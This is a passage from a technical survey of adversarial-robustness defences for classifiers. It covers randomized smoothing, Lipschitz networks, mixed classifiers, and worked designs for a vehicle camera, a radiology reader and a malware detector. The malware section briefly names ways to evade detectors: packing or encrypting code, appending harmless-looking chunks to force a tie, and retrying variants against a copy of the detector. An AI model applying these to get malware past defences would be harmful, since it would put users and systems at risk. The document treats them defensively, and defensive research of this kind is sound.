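With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. The result assumes that the attacker can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, and the proof doesn't show that this is possible with photographs.

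#### The case against

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If any two images from different classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the class of the nearest possible unaltered image. A cat picture that an attacker moves by up to r is still within r of a cat and more than r from every dog, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

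"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" measured the distances between images of different classes in common datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, more than three times the 0.063 separation needed for a radius of 8/255. The paper attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to training methods that don't make the network smooth enough around the data or that generalize poorly to new images.

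This proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class, not just 50,000 examples. The argument also assumes that the gap between the sampled images holds for all images. Bartoldson and colleagues' test with people is evidence against this assumption at 8/255, because about 7% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images had become ambiguous or looked like another class. If an altered copy now shows something else, a classifier that must give it the same label as the original will be wrong about at least one of them.

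Results from trained networks suggest that much of the accuracy loss is avoidable. Clean and robust accuracy rose together when engineers added generated images to the training data. In Bunzel's comparison, two robust networks had higher clean accuracy than their ordinarily trained counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. This is weak evidence, because the first network was matched only to a similar architecture and Bunzel took the ordinary ImageNet accuracies from an older training recipe. Some of the loss is probably unavoidable at radii large enough to change what a picture shows, and much less of it at smaller radii.

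#### The law of robustness

Another theory says that robustness requires a larger network, not lower accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) concerns networks that fit noisy training data more closely than the noise should allow. For n training examples with d input values each, a network with p weights that does this must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

√(n · d / p)

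As *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the consequence, a smooth fit with a constant that stays small needs far more than n · d weights. For CIFAR-10, n · d is about 154 million, within the range of current networks. For ImageNet it is about 190 billion, nearly 100 times the size of the largest LipNeXt. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' remark that Lipschitz networks often underfit and do much worse on ImageNet, although other causes could produce the same pattern.

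The law assumes noisy labels and data that satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which smooth functions stay close to their average almost everywhere. The right value of d is also unclear. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. If they effectively vary in 20 dimensions instead of 3,072, n · d for CIFAR-10 is only a million.

A later result by Wu and colleagues does not assume isoperimetry, but its bound is much weaker. Without this assumption, according to More and colleagues, the Lipschitz constant must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound has almost no practical effect. With d = 20, it is 1.7.

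None of this directly limits accuracy on new images. More and colleagues address part of that gap by proving that a smooth network that overfits noisy labels must have a higher worst-case loss on new data than on its training data. Write s² for the noise in the labels, T for the clean training loss and ρ for the attack radius. The difference is then at least

s² − (√T + Lρ)²

If s² = 0.25, T = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and L = 1, the difference is at least 0.21. With L = 4 the lower bound is zero, so the formula doesn't establish a difference. The proof uses squared loss, but most image classifiers use other losses, so it can't be used to predict how large the effect will be for them.

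#### Exponential misalignment

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that networks are fragile because they assign far too many images to each class. The paper estimates the number of dimensions in which the inputs assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with only about 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. If a network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, a picture of a dog is likely to be close to it.

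In the paper's tests of 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions. The most robust had an estimated dimension of about 150 to 250, still many times the figure for photographs. The networks also differ in size, data and training, so this correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. The human figure comes from photographs in a dataset, so the comparison also assumes that these represent everything a person would recognise as a cat.

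The theoretical part of the argument assumes that each region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in a random position. As the region's dimension rises from very low to the maximum, its average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. But 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, four times the largest ℓ2 change that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. The model therefore explains why a region gets closer as its dimension rises, but not why successful attacks can be so small.

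The argument also does not imply that a robust network must be less accurate. A network that labelled an image "cat" only when people would recognise it as a cat could still classify every ordinary cat photograph correctly.

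## How to choose and combine defences in three systems

No defence compared so far combines high clean accuracy, a useful proof and a fast answer, so researchers have tried combining two in one system. A proof for one part does not automatically hold for the whole system, so a developer has to check in each case how much of it still applies.

### Adversarial training for a smoothed classifier

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate stays valid however the developer trains that classifier. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used this freedom to train on adversarial examples designed to fool the smoothed classifier. Their attack, SmoothAdv, looks for the change δ that maximises

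−ln( average over the noise η of p_y(x + δ + η) )

where p_y is the probability of the true class. An earlier attack took the logarithm for each noisy copy first and averaged afterwards, which made it much weaker. Two possible attacks and two noisy copies show why:

| | True-class probability, copy 1 | Copy 2 | Average probability | −ln of the average | Average of −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 3.51 |
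| Attack B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Attack B harms the smoothed classifier more because it lowers the average probability further. SmoothAdv selects B, but the earlier attack selects A, which sharply lowers the probability for one copy and barely changes it for the other.

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the best result at each radius among networks that also used pre-training or extra unlabelled images.

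| ℓ2 radius | Trained on noise only | SmoothAdv training | SmoothAdv with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 19% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier helped noticeably less, because it prepares the network for attacks on single images rather than on the vote.

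One of these 2019 networks certifies 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of about 0.43. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at almost the same radius, but its clean accuracy is 92.7%, compared with 86.2% for the smoothed network. The gain in certified accuracy requires more training time. With ten attack steps and eight noisy copies, each update takes 88 pairs of forward and backward passes per image, whereas ordinary training takes one. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used only one or two steps and a single copy.

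### Lipschitz constraints for a smoothed classifier

A smoothing certificate includes a deduction for sampling error. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, showed how a Lipschitz constraint on the base classifier can reduce it. They average a class's probability over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If that probability has a Lipschitz constant of L, its variance under the noise is at most σ²L². For a sample variance S, n copies and a failure probability α, they deduct

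√( 2 · S · ln(2/α) / n ) + 7 · ln(2/α) / ( 3(n − 1) )

Suppose the average is 0.9, with σ = 0.5, 10,000 copies and α = 0.001. If every copy gives either 0 or 1, the variance is 0.09 and the certified radius is 0.60. If L is 0.2, the variance is at most 0.01 and the radius is at least 0.62. The usual method of counting votes gives 0.61, so in this example the smaller sampling error barely increases the radius. Delattre and colleagues report clearly higher certified accuracy overall, but they also changed how the network turns scores into probabilities.

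The certificate still holds under this combination, but it keeps its small chance of error. The developer therefore still has to do the sampling and loses the deterministic guarantee that a Lipschitz network could provide alone.

### A robust network mixed with an accurate one

A mixed classifier runs a robust network and an ordinary, more accurate one, then averages their class probabilities. Let w be the weight on the robust network. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, proved that the mixture keeps the robust network's label whenever that network's top class leads every other class by at least

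(1 − w) / w

This holds even if the attacker completely controls the accurate network's output. With w = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the accurate network gives "dog" a probability of 1. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.20, the mixture gives them 0.56 and 0.36, so the label remains correct. On an unaltered picture of a dog, the robust network might give "cat" 0.40 and "dog" 0.38. If the accurate network gives "dog" a probability of 1, the mixture gives "cat" 0.32 and "dog" 0.50, which corrects the robust network's error.

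A certificate for the robust network therefore still holds, but with a smaller radius. If each class probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a lead of 0.50 certifies a radius of 0.25 for the robust network alone. Mixing uses up 0.25 of that lead, which halves the radius to 0.125.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) improved the mixture by transforming the robust network's scores so that its answers have more influence when it is confident and less when it is not. The robust networks are adversarially trained and have no certificate, so the mixture has none either. Each cell in the table's two middle columns gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. The attack is AutoAttack for the robust network, and for the mixture it is a version of AutoAttack adapted to the defence.

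| Test set | Robust network alone | Mixture | Extra computing per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 39% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 101% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. But its transformed scores can hide gradients, and the accurate network outputs only its top class to the mixture, which gives an attacker no gradient. The designers therefore attacked a smoother copy of the mixture. When that copy kept the full transformation, the measured CIFAR-100 accuracy was 42.97% instead of 41.80%, a small case of gradient masking. A buyer should want an independent team to repeat the attack.

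### Refusal of inputs with small margins

An attacker who can make only small changes to an image can push it only a little way past the decision boundary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* uses this to decide which inputs to refuse. In a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε of a correctly classified image has a margin of at most √2 · L · ε. A system that refuses every input with a margin at or below this limit therefore refuses every successful attack within ε, but it also refuses any clean input with a margin that small.

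This is the strict policy described earlier, which refuses inputs whose certified radius is below ε. Yet for SortNet at ε = 0.3, the paper reports that its own rule refuses 31.5% of clean images and the older one refuses 59.0%. The same rule on the same network cannot give two different counts, so the tests must have computed the margins or the constant differently, which makes the reported reduction in refusals doubtful.

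For ordinary networks, where no useful value of L exists, the method estimates a local value by attacking the received input and measuring how quickly the margin falls. The guarantee holds only if the estimate is high enough for the path between the received image and the original. The defender doesn't have the original, so the system cannot check this condition in operation. On ImageNet at ε = 0.5, one version refused 32.8% of clean images and 99.3% of adversarial examples. The condition held for 80.4% of the adversarial examples. When the attack targeted the detector itself, the system still refused 98.0% of adversarial examples, but only 25.4% met the condition. A slower estimate raised that share to 95.7%. These test results are good, but they don't prove that the guarantee holds for any particular decision.

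### Two networks that must agree

A simpler combination uses one certified classifier and one uncertified classifier, and gives an answer only when their labels match. Suppose the certified classifier labels an image correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. No change within ε can alter that label, so the system can only give the correct answer or abstain, whatever the second classifier does.

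The attacker can still force abstentions by fooling the uncertified classifier. The system also abstains when the two classifiers disagree on clean images. If their error rates on clean images are e₁ and e₂, they disagree on at most e₁ + e₂ of those images. The rule follows from the certificate, but only tests on the system's own data can show whether people can handle the abstentions.

### The vehicle camera

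The camera's time limit rules out most uses of smoothing. For smoothing, the next table uses 0.6 ms per copy, the speed of Lei and colleagues' fastest network on a data-centre graphics card. For single networks, it uses the 5 ms assumed earlier.

| Method | Forward passes per frame | Passes per second at 30 frames | Time per frame on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing certificate | 10,000 | 300,000 | 6 s |
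| Smoothing prediction | 100 | 3,000 | 60 ms |
| Lipschitz-constrained or adversarially trained network | 1 | 30 | 5 ms |
| Both networks, one after the other | 2 | 60 | 10 ms |

The classifier has 15 ms. Certifying every frame by smoothing would occupy about 180 data-centre cards. A 100-vote prediction would need at least four cards working on each frame in parallel, and would still give no certificate. The margin detector is also too slow, because its fastest version took 71 ms for a CIFAR-10 image and 190 ms for an ImageNet image.

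The best choice under these requirements is to use both an adversarially trained network and a Lipschitz-constrained one and compare their readings. The Lipschitz-constrained network provides the required proof of robustness to small pixel changes. The developer trains the other network on altered signs, including signs with stickers of many shapes and colours, and measures its accuracy on photographs of real signs with stickers. If the networks disagree, the car treats the sign as unread and relies on its map and other sensors.

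If the two networks did as well on signs as the best ones do on CIFAR-10, their error rates would be 7.3% and 6.3%, and they would disagree on at most 13.6% of clean frames. A sign that stays in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames, so many signs would still get a clear reading. But the frames are not independent, because a dirty or faded sign is hard to read in all of them. The developer therefore has to count unread signs on recorded drives as well as unread frames.

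Critics could fairly say that this design's proof covers the wrong danger, because the certified ℓ2 radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, while the stickers in the earlier example have a norm of 12.2, more than 80 times as large. The second network therefore mainly guards against sensor noise, and it takes 5 ms per frame and causes extra abstentions. It also makes sticker attacks harder, since a sticker must make both networks output the same wrong label, but this benefit is unproven.

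If the Lipschitz network leaves too many signs unread, the developer should remove it and ask the safety team to accept test results for small pixel changes as well. A practical proof against stickers would change the choice of defences more. In a method by Levine and colleagues, a network labels many small parts of an image separately, and each label counts as a vote. For example, a 32-by-32 image can be divided into 32 overlapping vertical strips, each four pixels wide. A sticker seven pixels wide touches at most ten strips and can change the gap between two classes by at most 20 votes, so it cannot overturn a larger lead. At 0.6 ms per strip, the vote would take about 19 ms, which is close to the limit. The developer would adopt the method if it ran in 15 ms and still read clean signs accurately.

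### The radiology reader

The hospital has plenty of time for each image, but it has few attackers. A defence that lowers clean accuracy causes errors every day to prevent a rare event. Let a be the share of images that someone has attacked, d the loss of clean accuracy, and r the accuracy of the defended model under attack. If an undefended model fails on every attacked image, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

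a · r > (1 − a) · d

Bunzel's averages for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm give d = 3.5% and r = 76%. On those figures, a would have to exceed 4.4%, or 44 attacked images among the hospital's 1,000 a day. With one attack a month, the defence would cause about 1,050 extra errors in 30,000 images and stop 0.76 attacks on average. It would make sense only if an attack did about 1,400 times as much harm as an ordinary error. These accuracies come from pictures of animals and vehicles, so the hospital needs to measure its own, but modestly different accuracies would not change the answer because the extra errors so far outnumber the attacks stopped.

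The ordinary network should therefore still read the images, with a smoothed classifier as a check. The system reports a result when both give the same label, and sends the image to a radiologist when they differ or the smoothed classifier abstains. The smoothing guarantee against wrong answers still holds, with its 0.1% chance of error. An ordinary image gets a wrong automatic answer only if both classifiers give the same wrong label.

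The design is practical only if it sends no more than 100 images a day for review. If the smoothed classifier abstains on 1% of images, as Cohen and colleagues' classifier did on ImageNet with 10,000 copies, that leaves 90 reviews for disagreements, so the two classifiers can differ on at most 9% of images. The check needs only about 1.7 hours a day, so computing time is not an obstacle.

Medical research gives some support for smoothing. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) produced what they describe as the first certified baseline for medical segmentation. They combined smoothing with a diffusion model that removes the added noise, and tested it on five public datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopies. Certified Dice scores stayed high even for heavily perturbed images. The Dice score is twice the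 overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by their sum.

A model can get a high Dice score on a large area and still miss a small part of it. If it correctly outlines 9,900 pixels of a 10,000-pixel region and misses only a 100-pixel growth at the edge, it scores 0.995. Massena and colleagues' polyp results, described earlier, call for similar caution. Neither study shows that a model can reliably flag a suspected tumour under attack.

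The main weakness of the proposed check is that a smoothed classifier may miss faint tumours even without an attack. The ordinary network would then be the only protection, and an insider who fooled it would get a "clear" result from both models. The check is not worth keeping if certified accuracy on X-rays with small tumours falls below the agreed minimum, or if reviews exceed 100 a day.

Digital signatures are cheaper and may remove the need for a specially defended network. The attacker in this example edits stored images, so the scanner could sign each image, and the reader could refuse any image whose signature no longer matches. This detects edits of any size without reducing accuracy. If the hospital can protect the signing keys and no attacker can alter images before the scanner signs them, it should use signatures with an ordinary network.

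### The malware detector

For the malware detector, a limit on the number of bytes the malware's author may overwrite or add is more suitable than a pixel norm, which does not describe the changes the author can make. None of the image certificates therefore helps the detector directly.

Derandomized smoothing, the method that Levine and colleagues used for image patches, can prove robustness within such a limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies it to files:

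1. Split the file into separate chunks of z bytes, and pad the last one if it is too short.
2. Run the base classifier on each chunk alone.
3. Count the votes for "malicious" and "harmless", and return the class with more votes.
4. Work out how many chunks the attacker could have affected, and certify the result if those chunks could not have changed the winner.

The system evaluates every chunk instead of a random sample, so the certificate is deterministic. It processes each byte only once, so the total computation is modest. DRSM (Saha et al., 2024) is another malware classifier built on derandomized smoothing.

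Take a file of 1,048,576 bytes and chunks of 4,096 bytes, which gives 256 votes. Suppose that 150 are for "malicious" and 106 for "harmless". If an attacker overwrites p consecutive bytes, the number of chunks affected is at most

⌈(p − 1) / z⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Overwriting 10,000 bytes affects at most four chunks. At worst, all four switch sides and the vote becomes 146 to 110, so the file is still classified as malicious. The attacker would have to switch 22 chunks to force a tie.

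Adding data is easier. Appending 44 harmless-looking chunks, about 180 kilobytes, also forces a tie, and the program usually still works. The developer can prevent this by flagging every file with at least 20 chunks voted malicious, because appended data cannot lower that count. But large harmless files can reach the threshold by chance. If 1% of harmless chunks are wrongly voted malicious, a one-megabyte harmless file averages 2.6 such votes, while an eight-megabyte one averages about 20 and would often be flagged.

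Inserting data near the start of a file can change the contents of every later chunk. *RS-Del* (2023) handles this by certifying robustness in edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one file into another. An inserted byte counts as one edit, no matter how many bytes it moves. The classifier's output is decided by a vote over copies of the file with random parts deleted.

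For this system, the main defence should be adversarial training on edits that leave the program working. Only the malicious training files need to be edited. A chunk vote with a fixed threshold can run alongside the trained detector. The system blocks a file if both detectors flag it and runs it in isolation if only one does. If the chunk vote has a valid certificate for a malicious file, an attacker cannot make that file pass as harmless by overwriting it within the certified limit. If the system receives a million harmless files a day and may isolate at most 1% of them, the two detectors can disagree on at most 10,000 of those files a day.

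This certificate gives no protection against an author who changes the whole file. Malware authors often compress or encrypt a program and attach a short piece of code that unpacks it at launch. This changes almost every chunk but leaves the program's behaviour intact. They also have a copy of the detector and can try new versions until one passes. Regular tests by people who know the defence therefore matter more here than the certificate, and the developer should add each successful evasion to the training data.

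The developer can also use those tests to decide whether to keep the chunk vote. If it rarely catches files that the main detector misses, or if it sends too many harmless files to isolation, the developer should drop it. The system could then use its isolation capacity for files that are packed or otherwise suspicious, because watching a program run reveals behaviour that may not be apparent from its bytes.

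### What to retest after a change

Test results and certificates apply to one version of a model and one kind of input. The table lists the tests a team should repeat after common changes, in addition to checking clean accuracy.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Empirical robust accuracy, certified accuracy and the abstention rate | The full attack procedure, the certificates on the test set and the count of abstentions |
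| Compression to fewer bits or fewer weights | The Lipschitz constant, the vote shares and the usefulness of gradients | The bound for each layer, the smoothing certificates and an attack that bypasses the rounding |
| New camera or scanner | The meaning of ε, the noise level and the physical tests | The threat model, the choice of σ, the abstention count and new photographs of altered objects |
| New version of one network in a pair | The rate of disagreement and any tuned weights | An attack on the whole system and the count of disagreements |

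Retraining a network can greatly change its abstention rate, even if its design stays the same. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, the margin detector rejected 29.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1 after ordinary training, 13.8% after training on noisy images and 7.6% after adversarial training. With a 10% limit on abstentions, only the adversarially trained network would be acceptable.

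After compressing a model, the team has to check its defence again. In a Lipschitz-constrained network, rounding the weights can slightly raise each layer's Lipschitz constant, so the team has to recompute the certified radii. The smoothing theorem still holds for a compressed base classifier, but the team has to count the votes again. If an adversarially trained network becomes more accurate under AutoAttack after compression, the increase may indicate gradient masking, and the team should repeat the attack with BPDA before trusting the gain.

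A new sensor can change the threat model even if the network stays the same. If a new camera has twice as many pixels in each direction, an ℓ2 requirement of 0.5 has to rise to 1.0 to cover the same visible alterations. A new X-ray machine may produce different contrast or noise, which can increase abstentions even without an attack.

A developer has to retune a mixed classifier when its robust half changes. In Bai and colleagues' tests of MixedNUTS, attacking 1,000 CIFAR-100 images for the tuning took about an hour on one graphics card, and the ImageNet attack took almost three hours. The tuning does not depend on the accurate half, so the developer can replace that network without retuning, but still has to test the new pair against attacks.

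After any of these changes, a team can first test the new version on the adversarial examples that fooled the previous one. If any still work, the team has found a failure early and with little effort. If none do, the team still has to create new examples against the new version, because an attacker will do the same.
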